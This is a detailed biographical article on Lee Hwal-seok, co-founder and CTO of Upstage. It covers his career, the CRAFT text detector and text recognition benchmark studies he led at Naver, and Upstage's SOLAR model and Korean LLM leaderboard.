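# Lee Hwal-seok, co-founder and CTO of Upstage

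## Career and present position in dated records

Lee Hwal-seok (이활석), who publishes research as Hwalsuk Lee, is a South Korean engineer and the chief technology officer (CTO) of Upstage, an artificial intelligence company that Lee started in October 2020 with Sung Kim and Park Eun-jung. Before that, Lee led the computer vision (image AI) group at Naver Clova, the AI division of the South Korean search company Naver. Lee's career moved from surveillance cameras to computer games, then to software that reads text in photographs, and finally to language models, following the commercial course of AI in South Korea fairly closely. Press coverage of Upstage mostly quotes Kim, the chief executive, so Lee's own role is harder to establish.

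Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns text in an image, such as a photographed receipt or a scanned insurance claim, into characters a computer can process. It usually works in two steps. Text detection finds where the text is in the image, and text recognition then identifies the characters in each piece of text, so a word missed in the first step can't be recognised in the second. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Upstage sells several LLMs under the name Solar.

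Researchers in both fields compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or images with a scoring rule. In *업스테이지, AI 정보 최신성 검증하는 한국어 벤치마크 2종 공개*, 김 (2026) describes Ko-FreshQA, a benchmark that Upstage released on 3 December 2026. It consists of 3,550 questions in Korean whose correct answers change over time, such as the current base interest rate. Developers can practise on 550 of them, and scores on the other 3,000 determine how models rank on a public leaderboard.

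### From video coding to computer vision

The fullest dated outline of Lee's career is a short biography attached to *The Current and Future of the AI B2B Market* (2026), KAIST's announcement of a lecture by Lee on 27 April 2026. Lee earned a doctorate at KAIST, a science and technology university.

| Years | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | KAIST | Doctorate in electrical and electronic engineering |
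| 2011–2016 | Hanwha Techwin | Researcher, Vision Technology Group |
| 2016–2017 | NCSOFT | Researcher on computer vision, AI Center |
| 2017–2020 | Naver Clova | Visual AI Lead |
| 2020–present | Upstage | CTO |

Lee explained the moves between these jobs at StartupTing, a KAIST event where startups talk to students and take their questions. KAIST (2022) posted an English review of the event on 30 October 2022, but the event took place well before that, probably in spring 2021. The review's images are in a folder for April 2021, and another speaker from Upstage described GEM, a language benchmark released in 2021, as new that year. The review is an organiser's first-person retelling, not a transcript, which matters for some of the details below.

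By this account, Lee's doctoral thesis was about video codecs, which are methods of compressing video. Lee then worked on closed-circuit television at Techwin, a surveillance camera maker. While there, Lee read a paper by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, felt an urge to switch to AI, bought a graphics processor (the kind of chip researchers use to train neural networks) and started experimenting. The review does not name the paper. It may have been about programs that learned to play Atari games or Go, since these were DeepMind's best-known work of those years and would fit Lee's next job, but this is a guess.

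Lee next joined NCSOFT, a games company, to work on AI full time. Lee developed a bot for one-to-one fights and studied generative models (neural networks that produce new images or other content) as a way to make game development cheaper. Lee also lectured on autoencoders and published code for a collection of generative models online. According to the review, the code attracted attention and led to "a collaboration with Google and Reddit". It is unclear what that collaboration was, and the original remark may only have been that people shared the code on Reddit, a discussion site.

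Lee moved to Naver in 2017 to bring AI services to more customers, and first worked on Clova OCR, the division's text-reading software. Lee became responsible for all of computer vision later, after Lee's team had built dozens of services for use in South Korea and abroad. The 2026 biography lists this period as "Visual AI Lead (2017 ~ 2020)", but if the StartupTing account is right, Lee did not hold that position for all three years.

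### Where the accounts disagree

According to the StartupTing review, Lee worked at Samsung Techwin for 15 years, which conflicts with the other records. He co-founded Upstage only nine years after finishing his doctorate, and he also worked at NCSOFT and Naver during that time. His biography leaves room for about five years at Techwin, so "15" may well be a mistake for "5" made in the talk, the organiser's notes or the translation. The different company names are consistent with each other, since Samsung sold Techwin to the Hanwha group in 2015 and Lee would have joined the firm under one name and left it under the other.

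The number of papers from Lee's years at Naver is harder to settle. The review gives 11, but the *Hwalsuk Lee* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists eight conference and workshop papers for 2019 and 2020. One of the eight is from a conference held in December 2020, after Lee had left. The page also lists seven preprints, which are versions put online before or alongside formal publication, but each is an earlier copy of one of the eight papers. Counting them separately would give 15, which does not match the review's figure either. Lee may have included papers in Korean, unpublished manuscripts or work that dblp does not cover. Eight is the safer figure to use because a reader can check each title.

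dblp has nothing at all by Lee from before 2019. So the bibliography leaves the doctorate, the five years at Techwin and the time at NCSOFT without a single paper, and it is no help in identifying the thesis. The StartupTing review supplies the subject and the 2026 biography supplies the department and the years, but neither has a title. Anyone who wanted to know what Lee contributed to video coding would have to start from the university's library.

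A prize from Lee's time at Naver is similarly hard to confirm. According to the review, Lee won at the "OCR World Championships", but no well-known contest has that name. The phrase would fit the competitions in reading text in images held alongside ICDAR, the main academic conference on document analysis, and Lee co-authored a paper at an ICDAR workshop in 2019. The win was probably a team's, but the review gives no year, task or team, and Upstage's announcement about opening a Hong Kong branch credits Lee only with "global results" at Naver. Until someone can match the claim to a published ranking, it rests on Lee's own description, put into English by someone else.

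*The AI Boom Has Arrived*, a 2023 interview with Park in The Asia Business Daily, describes Lee as having led Naver Clova. This is almost certainly wrong. The Milken Institute's biographical page *Sung Kim* lists Kim as founding head of Clova AI from 2017 to 2020, the years in question, and both KAIST and Upstage describe Lee as head of Visual AI, one group within the division. The newspaper produced the English text with the help of AI translation, which may have dropped a word or two. The article also gives two dates for Upstage's founding, 2020 in the main text and 2022 in the profile of Park at the end.

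### The founding of Upstage

All three founders came from Naver, and Upstage described their roles there in a founding story published for its second anniversary in 2022. Kim, who became chief executive, had headed Clova AI. He had come to Naver from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he used machine learning to predict software bugs and write source code, and many South Koreans knew him from a free online course on deep learning. Park, who became chief science officer, had led the team behind the models for Papago, Naver's translation service. Lee had led the Visual AI team, which the company says covered every aspect of computer vision, including OCR.

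Sources usually list three founders of Upstage, and the company's own founding story names only Kim, Lee and Park. The Asia Business Daily's 2026 article *Interview with Soh Haein, Head of Education at Upstage* also describes Soh as a co-founder who joined from Nvidia. The newspaper may be using "co-founder" to mean an early member of the team.

The idea for the company came from Kim's conversations with Naver's business contacts. Many of these firms had large amounts of data and their own IT departments but still could not get AI to work in their business, because nobody there had experience with it. Kim told the StartupTing audience that such firms needed "AI planners", people who could decide where a model would be useful. Park gave a similar account in the 2023 interview, but emphasized that the three had developed technology for particular services at Naver and wanted to sell the technology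 itself, to anyone.

In Upstage's first months, Lee handled finance as well as engineering, according to an interview in The Asia Business Daily. The company had no administrative staff, so the founders divided the office work among themselves, and Park took on personnel. It is unclear from the interview how long this lasted. Lee's finance role is one of the few concrete details on record about what he himself did in the early company.

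Upstage began much like a consultancy. In less than a year, more than 100 companies in finance, education, manufacturing and other industries asked it for advice, and three needs kept coming up: software to read documents, systems that recommend products to individual customers, and search by meaning instead of exact words. Document reading was the closest of the three to Lee's work at Naver. Upstage turned it into a product called Document AI, which extracts structured information from business documents. It also combined its technology for all three needs in the AI Pack, a set of ready-made models and the tools to manage and run them, for customers who would not write code. In 2022 the AI Pack was still some months from its official release.

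An early customer, the fashion company Brandi, tried out Upstage's recommendation system. Upstage reported that clicks and purchases in the trial rose to as much as twice the level under Brandi's existing algorithm, but this is the seller's own figure and gives only the maximum. In June 2022 the telecommunications company LG Uplus signed a contract for a search engine that would pick out emotional keywords from reviews of videos. By the 2023 interview, Upstage's clients included two large insurers, Samsung Life and Hanwha Life, and the steelmaker POSCO. Upstage also advertised its skill through Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, where it counted ten gold medals within a year and a half of its founding. Lee is not among the four medal-winning employees named in the founding story.

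### Present position

The latest dated record of Lee's post, under either spelling of the name, appears to be the biography of April 2026, which lists Lee as CTO from 2020 "to present". Four months earlier, The Asia Business Daily's *Key Developers from Naver, Rumors of 'Daum' Acquisition* also named Lee as CTO and co-founder. News about the company since the biography, up to the benchmark release of 3 December 2026, quotes Kim and does not mention Lee. This is weak evidence that Lee has left, since a chief executive normally speaks for a company, and the departure of a co-founder during preparations for a stock listing would probably have made the news. It is reasonable to assume that Lee was still CTO at the end of 2026, though the evidence is about seven months old.

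On 16 June 2026 Kim announced a group called Upstage Company. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage, Preparing for IPO with Daum and Timely* (2026), it joins Upstage to two firms it had just bought. Timely runs a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and AXZ operates Daum, one of South Korea's oldest web portals. Upstage had by then raised about 730 billion won, roughly $480 million, and had more than 200 corporate customers in countries including South Korea, the United States and Japan. It is still a small company. 이 (2026), in *AI 모델부터 포털까지…업스테이지 컴퍼니, 에이전트 시대 연다*, put the staff at 180 in June, up from 160 in 2023. Preparations for a stock listing had got as far as choosing the lead underwriter. Cha (2026), in *Upstage eyes $3.3B valuation as AI startup races toward year-end IPO*, wrote of a listing by the end of the year at up to 5 trillion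 won, but a day later Kim said only that the company was still discussing the schedule. An investment round that closed in April had valued Upstage at more than 1 trillion won. On 9 November the company announced that the chipmaker Nvidia was due to join Amazon and AMD among its investors, as 이 (2026) reported in *업스테이지, 아마존·AMD 이어 엔비디아 투자 받는다*. It did not disclose the amount.

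## Published research on reading text in images at Naver

The Naver team's two main papers on reading text both date from 2019, and Lee is the last and corresponding author of each. Youngmin Baek was first author of the paper on the text detector CRAFT, and Jeonghun Baek was first author of a comparison of text recognition models. According to dblp, the first paper appeared at CVPR and the second at ICCV, two leading computer vision conferences. In this field, the first author usually does most of the experiments and writing, and the last author is usually the senior researcher in charge, which fits Lee's post as head of visual AI. Neither paper lists individual contributions. Lee may have set the direction, supplied some of the ideas or mainly kept the work going, so it is safest to credit the results to the team and the leadership to Lee.

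### CRAFT: finding text one character at a time

Most text detectors of the time looked for whole words and drew a box around each. This works badly when a word curves around a logo or runs the length of a banner, because no single box fits it well. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Character Region Awareness for Text Detection*, introduced a detector that looks for single characters and then joins neighbouring ones into words. (The Lee in second place is Bado Lee, another member of the team.)

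CRAFT is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image. It outputs two scores for each point in the image. The region score is the probability that the point is the centre of a character. The affinity score is the probability that the point is the centre of the gap between two adjacent characters of the same word, so it should be close to zero between words.

To train the network, the team needed images labelled with the correct scores. They marked each character with a Gaussian heatmap, a round spot that is brightest in the middle and fades towards the edge, rather than labelling each pixel as either character or background. They stretched the spot to fit the box around the character, even where perspective had skewed the box. For the affinity score, they built extra boxes between neighbouring characters. The diagonals of a character's box divide it into triangles,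 and the centres of the upper and lower triangles of two adjacent characters give the four corners of the box between them. Because each filter only has to cover one character or one gap, CRAFT can find a very long word without any filter covering all of it.

The difficulty was that only computer-generated images came with a box around every character. Collections of real photographs had a box around each word and a transcription of it. The team therefore trained the network on synthetic images for 50,000 steps and then let it make the missing labels itself. For each word in a photograph, the method works like this:

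1. Cut the word out of the photograph.
2. Run the partly trained network on it to get region scores.
3. Split the scores into characters with the watershed algorithm, which treats the score map as a landscape and divides it along the low ground between peaks.
4. Draw a box around each character and map the boxes back onto the photograph.

A partly trained network often splits a word wrongly, but the transcription gives the number of letters there should be. If a word has *l* letters and the network finds *c* characters, the confidence in the new labels is:

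confidence = (*l* − min(*l*, |*l* − *c*|)) / *l*

If the network splits an eight-letter word into six characters, the split gets a confidence of (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If it finds only three, the confidence is (8 − 5)/8 = 0.375. The team found that labels with a confidence below 0.5 harmed training, so the method replaces those splits with eight equal parts and sets the confidence to 0.5. During training, errors inside a word are weighted by its confidence. The check is crude because it counts characters but ignores their positions, so eight boxes in the wrong places would score 1. It apparently worked well enough, probably because a network that finds exactly eight peaks in an eight-letter word has usually found the letters.

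To turn the scores into boxes, CRAFT marks every pixel whose region score or affinity score is above a threshold, then groups touching marked pixels (connected components). High affinity scores connect the letters of a word, so each group should be one word. CRAFT then draws the smallest rotated rectangle that encloses the group or, for curved text, a polygon that follows the characters.

The usual score for a detector is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its boxes that are right) and recall (the share of the real words that it finds). Baek and colleagues reported these results:

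| Benchmark | Kind of text | CRAFT | Best rival, detection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDAR 2013 | Clear English text, mostly horizontal | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| ICDAR 2015 | English text caught by chance in the picture | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| ICDAR 2017 | Nine languages | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| MSRA-TD500 | Long lines in English and Chinese | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| TotalText | Curved words | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| CTW-1500 | Curved lines | 83.5 | 75.6 |

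CRAFT's lead is largest on curved text, as expected from its design. The last column favors CRAFT, however, because some of its rivals were built to both find and read text and do better when trained on both tasks. One of them, FOTS, scored 89.8 on ICDAR 2015 when trained this way, well above CRAFT's 86.9, though it scored lower than CRAFT on the 2013 and 2017 tests. FOTS was also faster, at 23.9 frames a second against 8.6, but the two speeds were measured on different equipment and the authors gave them for reference only.

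The authors wrote that CRAFT did well on three benchmarks without training on their images. This is strictly true of MSRA-TD500 and TotalText. CTW-1500 labels whole lines of text instead of words, so the authors added a small second network to join words together and trained it on that benchmark's images.

CRAFT was weaker on Bangla and Arabic, which have joined letters and were missing from the synthetic images. It also separates words by visible gaps, whereas the benchmarks' labellers sometimes separated them by meaning. Baek and colleagues expected training the detector together with a recogniser to help with this.

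*Character Region Attention For Text Spotting* (Baek, Shin and colleagues, 2020), with Youngmin Baek again as first author and Lee as last, combined a modified CRAFT and a recogniser in one system, CRAFTS. The detector's map of character centres helps the recogniser find each character, and training uses the recogniser's errors to adjust the detector. The team also replaced the affinity boxes with thin lines between characters, because the boxes often gave impossible coordinates for vertical text, which is common in East Asian languages.

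CRAFTS scored 78.7 for finding and reading the curved words in TotalText, eight points above the best earlier result. It scored 77.5 without the character map, so most of the lead must have come from other parts of the system. The detection score on ICDAR 2015 barely rose, from 86.9 to 87.1, and the authors again blamed disagreement over where one word ends and the next begins. Joint training improved the reading but does not seem to have solved that problem.

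### Why recognition models were hard to compare

Baek, Kim and colleagues showed in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (2019) that researchers were comparing text recognition models using numbers that did not measure the same thing. They trained CRNN, a recognition model from 2015, on one fixed set of images and tested it on the two versions of ICDAR 2015 then in use. CRNN read 69.4% of the words correctly in the version with 1,811 images and 64.2% in the version with 2,077. The smaller version leaves out, among other things, some of the most rotated and curved words. The difference was 5.2 points, and they considered even 0.8 points a huge gap in this field.

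The ICDAR 2003 training set and the ICDAR 2013 test set also shared 34 photographs, containing 215 words, so a model trained on the first and tested on the second would be tested partly on images from its training data. Published figures for older models could be too low. CRNN's inventors had reported 78.2% on IIIT5K, another benchmark, but the Naver team's own version reached 81.2% with the same training data and 82.9% with more. A new model could therefore appear to beat CRNN simply because it was trained more carefully.

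To compare models fairly, Baek and colleagues divided recognition into four stages and took the options for each stage from existing models, which gave 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. They trained every combination on the same 14.4 million synthetic word images and tested it on the same 8,539 real ones, with five runs each to reduce the effect of chance.

| Stage | Purpose | Options | Gain on regular / irregular text |
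|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Straighten tilted or curved text | None, TPS | TPS: +1.1 / +3.4 |
| Feature extraction | Turn the image into features useful for reading | VGG, RCNN, ResNet | ResNet over VGG: +3.8 / +7.1 |
| Sequence modelling | Use neighbouring letters as context | None, BiLSTM | BiLSTM: +2.5 / +4.5 |
| Prediction | Output the characters | CTC, attention | Attention: +1.7 / +2.6 |

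The gains are in percentage points, averaged over all the combinations that contain the option. Every upgrade helped more with irregular text, but the upgrades differed greatly in the time and memory they needed. Together, ResNet, BiLSTM and TPS raised the fastest combination's accuracy from 69.5% to 82.9% and its time per image from 1.3 to 10.9 milliseconds. Attention, which produces one letter at a time and selects the part of the image to use for each, added only 1.1 points more and increased the time to 27.6 milliseconds. When memory is the constraint, the order reverses, because Attention adds almost no parameters, while ResNet increases an otherwise complete model from 7.2 to 49.6 million parameters for a gain of 1.7 points. The best design may therefore differ between a phone app and a server.

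The choice of training data mattered more than some of these upgrades. The team's best model scored 80.0% when trained only on MJSynth, a set of 8.9 million synthetic words, and 75.6% when trained only on SynthText, which has 5.5 million. Trained on both, it scored 84.1%. Trained on a fifth of each set, 2.9 million images in all, it scored 81.3%, which was still better than with either complete set alone. At least with these two sets, the variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

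None of the 24 models could read 644 of the test images, or 7.5%. Typical cases were ornate brand lettering, vertical text, partly hidden words and very low resolution. Some failures were due to wrong labels in the benchmarks. The researchers checked every label and found 1.3% wrong when they considered only letters and digits, but 24.1% wrong when capitalization also had to match, so a model that distinguished capitals perfectly would have lost marks on these tests.

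### TedEval and CLEval: marks for partly right answers

Detection scores had a different fault. The most common rule, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area shared by the detected box and the correct box by the total area they cover, and accepts the detection if the result is above a threshold, normally 0.5. *CLEval* (Baek, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on deliberately damaged boxes from ICDAR 2013. Boxes covering only 60% of each word still scored 99.8, while boxes covering 40% scored zero. Words cut cleanly into three pieces also scored zero, although a recogniser could have read every letter.

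The team proposed two replacements. *TedEval* (Lee, Baek and Lee, 2019) described the first. Its lead author is Chae Young Lee, and Hwalsuk Lee is again listed last. TedEval places evenly spaced points inside a word's box, one for each letter, and checks which points the detected boxes cover. The second, CLEval, uses the same points for detection but can also score the reading by counting the letters that are correct and in the right order.

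If a detector splits the word "abcdef" into "abc" and "def", TedEval gives a recall of 6/6, because the boxes cover each letter exactly once, but a precision of 1/2, because each box holds three of the six letters. CLEval deducts one letter from the recall for the split, which gives a recall of (6 − 1)/6 = 5/6 and a precision of 6/6. If the software also misreads the "f" as a "g", five letters are right, and CLEval gives a recall of (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6 and a precision of 5/6. If the detector finds only "abc", TedEval gives 1/2 for both measures, and CLEval gives a recall of 3/6 and a precision of 3/3.

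The combined score for the clean split is therefore about 0.67 under TedEval and 0.91 under CLEval. Within a year, the same group had become much more lenient about splits. CLEval counts one split as equal to one missed letter, but the paper offers no experiment to support this choice.

Partial credit makes the most difference when the test includes reading. In the team's experiment, with one wrong letter in every word, the older all-or-nothing score was 0.0 and the CLEval score was 81.0. CLEval is more useful than the older score for developers who want to know whether a system is improving, but it is less useful for a bank that reads account numbers, since an account number with one wrong digit is worthless.

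TedEval also narrowed CRAFT's gap with FOTS on ICDAR 2015 from 2.9 points to 0.3, raising CRAFT's score from 86.9 to 90.9 and FOTS's from 89.8 to 91.2. Some suspicion is reasonable because TedEval's designers also built CRAFT, but older detectors such as EAST and WordSup gained more than CRAFT did, and FOTS stayed ahead.

Other researchers adopted CLEval. *Text Detection Forgot About Document OCR* (2022) used it to score both detection and reading on business documents. The study had to run CRAFT without adapting it to documents because the training code was not public. Overlap thresholds remained in use, however. In *GutenOCR* (2026), Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues mention CLEval as a finer-grained alternative but still use a 0.5 overlap in their own tests.

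### How software reads text in 2026

A developer starting today would probably not begin with separate programs for finding and reading text. *Do You Need Text Rectification?* (2026) lists CRAFT under the "traditional approach", in which detection mistakes carry over into recognition. The criticism of CRAFT is fair, but the Naver team had already tried to fix this problem in CRAFTS.

The newer approach uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and generates text. One example is OvisOCR3, which Alibaba described in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026). It has 0.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Depending on the instruction, it transcribes a page in reading order, rebuilds a table that runs over several pages, extracts chosen fields from a form or returns every word with its position. These tasks cover both of the old steps and much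 of the work that used to follow them. OvisOCR3 scored 96.74 on OmniDocBench, a benchmark for converting whole pages.

Knowing where the words are is still useful. Heidenreich and colleagues point out that a person checking a plain transcript has to compare all of it with the page. If the output includes boxes around the words, invented text shows up as a box over blank paper, and missed text as words on the page with no box.

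General-purpose models were still poor at locating text in mid-2026. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch Is Enough*, tested several on street scenes from ICDAR 2015, where GPT-5.4 scored 24.6 for detection and Gemini 3.1 Flash 43.2. Their own specialised system, which builds on a vision-language model, scored 79.5. CRAFT's 86.9 from 2019 is higher than all of these, but the comparison is loose because the general models had no special training for the test, newer ones have since come out, and the scoring may differ in detail. *Arbitrarily Shaped Scene Text Detection* (2021) warned that researchers had scored a single dataset, TotalText, under three different rules, with obviously different results. Still, a specialised detector was probably the better tool for this narrow task when Tang and colleagues ran their tests.

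Researchers still use CRAFT as a component of larger systems. *Developing an OCR model for Extracting Information from Invoices with Korean Language* (2026) says that it handles curved, long and deformed text, but lists its need for processing power and storage as a drawback. In *HERBIOME*, Abbad, Ariouat and colleagues (2026) use a version of CRAFT to digitise the labels, many of them handwritten, on dried plants in French museum collections. One program finds the labels on the sheet, CRAFT finds the words on each label, a third program reads them and a language model sorts the result into fields such as collector and date. The third program gets about 4% of characters wrong, but the finished records score only about 0.44 out of 1 for accuracy, and the Latin plant names are among the weakest fields. CRAFT returns its word boxes in no particular order, so Abbad and colleagues had to add a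 step that groups the words into lines and sorts them from left to right. OvisOCR3 puts the words in order as part of reading the page.

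## Published work on Korean language models and their evaluation at Upstage

In June 2023 Upstage formed a task force to get one of its models to the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on a set of English benchmarks. Upstage reached first place two months later with Llama-2-70b-instruct-v2. As its name indicates, Upstage had taken the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 (parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training) and trained it further to follow instructions. Upstage then tried to do as well with a much smaller model, and Lee co-wrote the paper about it.

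### SOLAR 10.7B and depth up-scaling

Larger models usually score higher, but training one from nothing is expensive. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, introduced a way to start from a smaller model that somebody else has already trained, which they called depth up-scaling. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, and the method makes the stack taller:

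1. Take a trained model with 32 layers. The team used the design of Llama 2 with the trained weights of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral.
2. Make a copy of it.
3. Delete the last 8 layers of the original and the first 8 layers of the copy, which leaves 24 in each.
4. Put the copy on top of the original. The new model has 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters.
5. Continue training on ordinary text, because the joined model at first performs worse than the one it came from.

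A model with *n* layers becomes one with 2(*n* − *m*) layers, where *m* is the number deleted from each copy. Upstage chose 48 layers to suit its hardware and to keep the model between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The team deleted these layers to make the join less abrupt. The new stack runs through layers 1 to 24 and then 9 to 32, so layer 9 of the copy receives the output of layer 24, although it was trained on the output of layer 8. If the team had stacked two complete copies, layer 1 would have followed layer 32, a jump back of 31 places instead of 15. Kim and colleagues think the smaller jump is why the model recovered quickly in step 5. This is plausible, but they did not train a model with complete copies for comparison. They also did not report how much text they used in step 5. SOLAR scored 66.04 before any tuning, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B, and the difference could be due to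 the added layers, the added training or both.

The main alternative was a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. This saves computation but needs special software to run well. A depth up-scaled model runs on the same software as the original.

Much of the final score came from what the team did next.

| Stage | Method | Average score |
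|---|---|---|
| Up-scaled model | Steps 1 to 5 above | 66.04 |
| Instruction tuning | Training on about 200,000 questions with answers | 70.03 |
| Alignment tuning | Training on pairs of answers, one marked as better | 73.42 |
| Merging | Averaging the weights of two tuned models | 74.00 |

The team measured the last three scores on its own computers. On the public leaderboard, the finished model averaged 74.20, above Qwen 72B (73.60), which is almost seven times its size but had not been tuned. Tuning raised SOLAR's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 45.04 to 71.43, and this accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions that tests knowledge, tuning added less than a point, and SOLAR remained 11 points behind Qwen.

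Test contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, was a common worry about leaderboard scores at the time. The team removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks from some of its tuning data, then ran a detection test in which a value above 0.9 indicates probable contamination. The results were 0.06 for ARC (science questions), 0.15 for MMLU, 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.70 for GSM8K (school mathematics). Kim and colleagues described all four as well below the threshold, though the GSM8K result was much closer to it than the others. They suggested that this result was higher because their mathematics training data resembled GSM8K. The test did not cover the other two benchmarks, and it used the untuned version of SOLAR as the reference, so it would probably have missed any questions that the model had learned before tuning.

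The main limitation acknowledged in the paper is that the team deleted eight layers mostly because of hardware limits and did not know whether another number would work better, since each attempt would have required another long training run. Others soon reused the method. *XMainframe* (2024) describes a model for old mainframe software that was built by cutting six layers from each copy of a 30-layer model, which also produced a 48-layer model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, cites the version of the SOLAR paper that appeared in the industry track of NAACL 2024, a major conference on language processing.

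Lee is 17th of the 18 authors and one of five corresponding authors. Unlike the Naver papers, this one has a note on who did what. Sanghoon Kim led the work on the base model, Chanjun Park led data and evaluation, and Wonsung Lee led the tuning. Hwalsuk Lee handled "the overall project operation". The note gives no reason to credit Hwalsuk Lee with inventing depth up-scaling.

### The Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard

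The benchmarks behind SOLAR's score were all in English. Upstage had by then opened a Korean counterpart, which took its first submissions in September 2023. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) described how it worked and what the first months of results showed. Lee is the last of the eight authors and the only corresponding author, the same position as on the main Naver papers. Of the Upstage language model papers discussed here, this one is the best evidence that Lee was the senior researcher in charge.

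The team's two principles were that the Korean leaderboard should match the English one closely enough for developers to compare results, and that its questions should stay private so that nobody could train on them. The leaderboard's five tasks make up a benchmark called Ko-H5.

| Task | Subject | Questions | Highest overlap with training data | Weeks until a model scored 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
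| Ko-ARC | Science | 1,100 | 0.24% | Not reached |
| Ko-HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 10,000 | 0.78% | 6 |
| Ko-MMLU | Exam questions | 14,000 | 0.92% | Not reached |
| Ko-TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 800 | 0.03% | 13 |
| Ko-CommonGen v2 | Common knowledge | 800 | 0.10% | 2 |

Ko-CommonGen v2 was new, and the other four were translated from English. GPT-4 produced a first translation, and a set of rules caught simple errors. Then 35 professional reviewers, averaging 7.5 years of experience, corrected the Korean. Specialist translators handled questions that needed expert knowledge, and their versions went through the checks again.

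Human review of the translations cost 80,000 dollars for Ko-ARC, Ko-MMLU and Ko-TruthfulQA. The team did not have Ko-HellaSwag reviewed because they estimated it would cost 720,000 dollars, so more than a third of the questions in Ko-H5 reached the leaderboard without a person checking the translation. The three reviewed sets have about 15,900 questions, so their review cost about 5 dollars a question, compared with an estimated 72 dollars for Ko-HellaSwag. Even if Ko-HellaSwag's questions are longer, a fourteenfold difference is hard to explain, and the estimate may be a slip for 72,000 dollars.

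Park and colleagues checked whether the questions had leaked by comparing them with three Korean training sets that high-ranking models had used. They counted even weak resemblances as matches, so the check should, if anything, have found too many. The highest match rate was 0.92% for Ko-MMLU, or about 129 of 14,000 questions. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers could have used other training data. The English originals of four tasks were also public, and a model that had learned the answers in English might well do better in Korean even if no Korean text matched.

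### Objections to the leaderboard

Keeping test questions private protects against cheating, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Lee's team at Naver had been able to count wrong labels in text recognition benchmarks because those benchmarks were public. A Korean developer who suspected a bad translation in Ko-HellaSwag could not check the data. The researchers behind the leaderboard's second version later conceded that private data may hinder transparency and reproducibility, though they kept it private. Keeping the data private was probably the right choice for an open contest with hundreds of entries, but Upstage could have reduced the problem by publishing a sample of each task.

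Upstage also had a conflict of interest, because its own models could compete on the leaderboard it ran. Seven of the eight people who wrote the leaderboard paper, including Lee, also wrote the SOLAR paper, so largely the same people wrote the test and built a model that competed on it. There is no evidence that they misused their access, and the paper acknowledges help from the National Information Society Agency, a government body, and a Korea University laboratory that supplied data. But it does not mention the conflict of interest among its limitations or describe any barrier between the private questions and the people training models, so developers had to trust Upstage to be fair.

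The choice of tasks also drew criticism. The original MMLU includes questions on American law and history, and translating them does not make them a test of what a Korean user needs. The team replied that shared tasks let developers compare progress in the two languages, and that Ko-CommonGen v2 was a task the English leaderboard lacked. Across models, scores on Ko-ARC, Ko-HellaSwag and Ko-MMLU rose and fell together, but Ko-CommonGen v2 scores correlated with them only moderately, so that task added information.

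Ko-CommonGen v2 was also the first task to become too easy to distinguish good models, since most of them soon did well on it. One model reached 60 points within about two weeks. Park and colleagues acknowledged this problem and proposed tracking how quickly models master each task, then adding harder ones. They also acknowledged that the leaderboard excluded models above 30 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to evaluate them.

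### The second season

In October 2024 a revised leaderboard replaced all five tasks with nine new ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) explained the change in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2*. Submissions had peaked in November and December 2023 and then fallen to 123 in July 2024, as developers found that a high rank did not mean a useful model. The paper shows a top first-season model's answer, which is full of stray symbols and awkward phrases.

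The old scoring method helps explain how such a model could rank so high. In the first season, the software scored a model by the probability it gave to each of several ready-made answers, so the model never had to write a sentence. Three of the new tasks, on mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions, require written answers. Scores on these three had a correlation of only 0.36 with first-season scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, which shows that the new tasks measure something different. It is less certain that they measure usefulness, because the paper's evidence for this is mostly a few sample answers.

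Four of the nine tasks came from Korean material and covered knowledge of Korea, social values, harmlessness and helpfulness. Experts adapted the other five from English. Testing SOLAR on the new set took 2,628 seconds instead of 20,544.

Lee is not an author of this paper. Only three of the six authors were at Upstage, and the corresponding author, Chanjun Park, had moved to Korea University. It is unclear whether the leaderboard still runs. Upstage cited the paper in January 2026, but the citation does not show that the site was still accepting models.

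### Solar Open and the government's model project

By 2026 Upstage was building much larger models for a South Korean government project to develop the country's own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). Several groups take part, and periodic evaluations eliminate some of them. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Upstage's first model for the project, which has 102 billion parameters. The model uses a mixture of experts, a design Upstage had avoided with SOLAR. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 process any given token (a word or part of a word), plus one that is always active, so only about 12 billion parameters are in use at a time.

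Korean training text was scarce, as Korean makes up about 0.8% of the indexed web. Upstage trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion generated by other models. It also built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with extra weight on Korean. A tokenizer designed around English breaks Korean into more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

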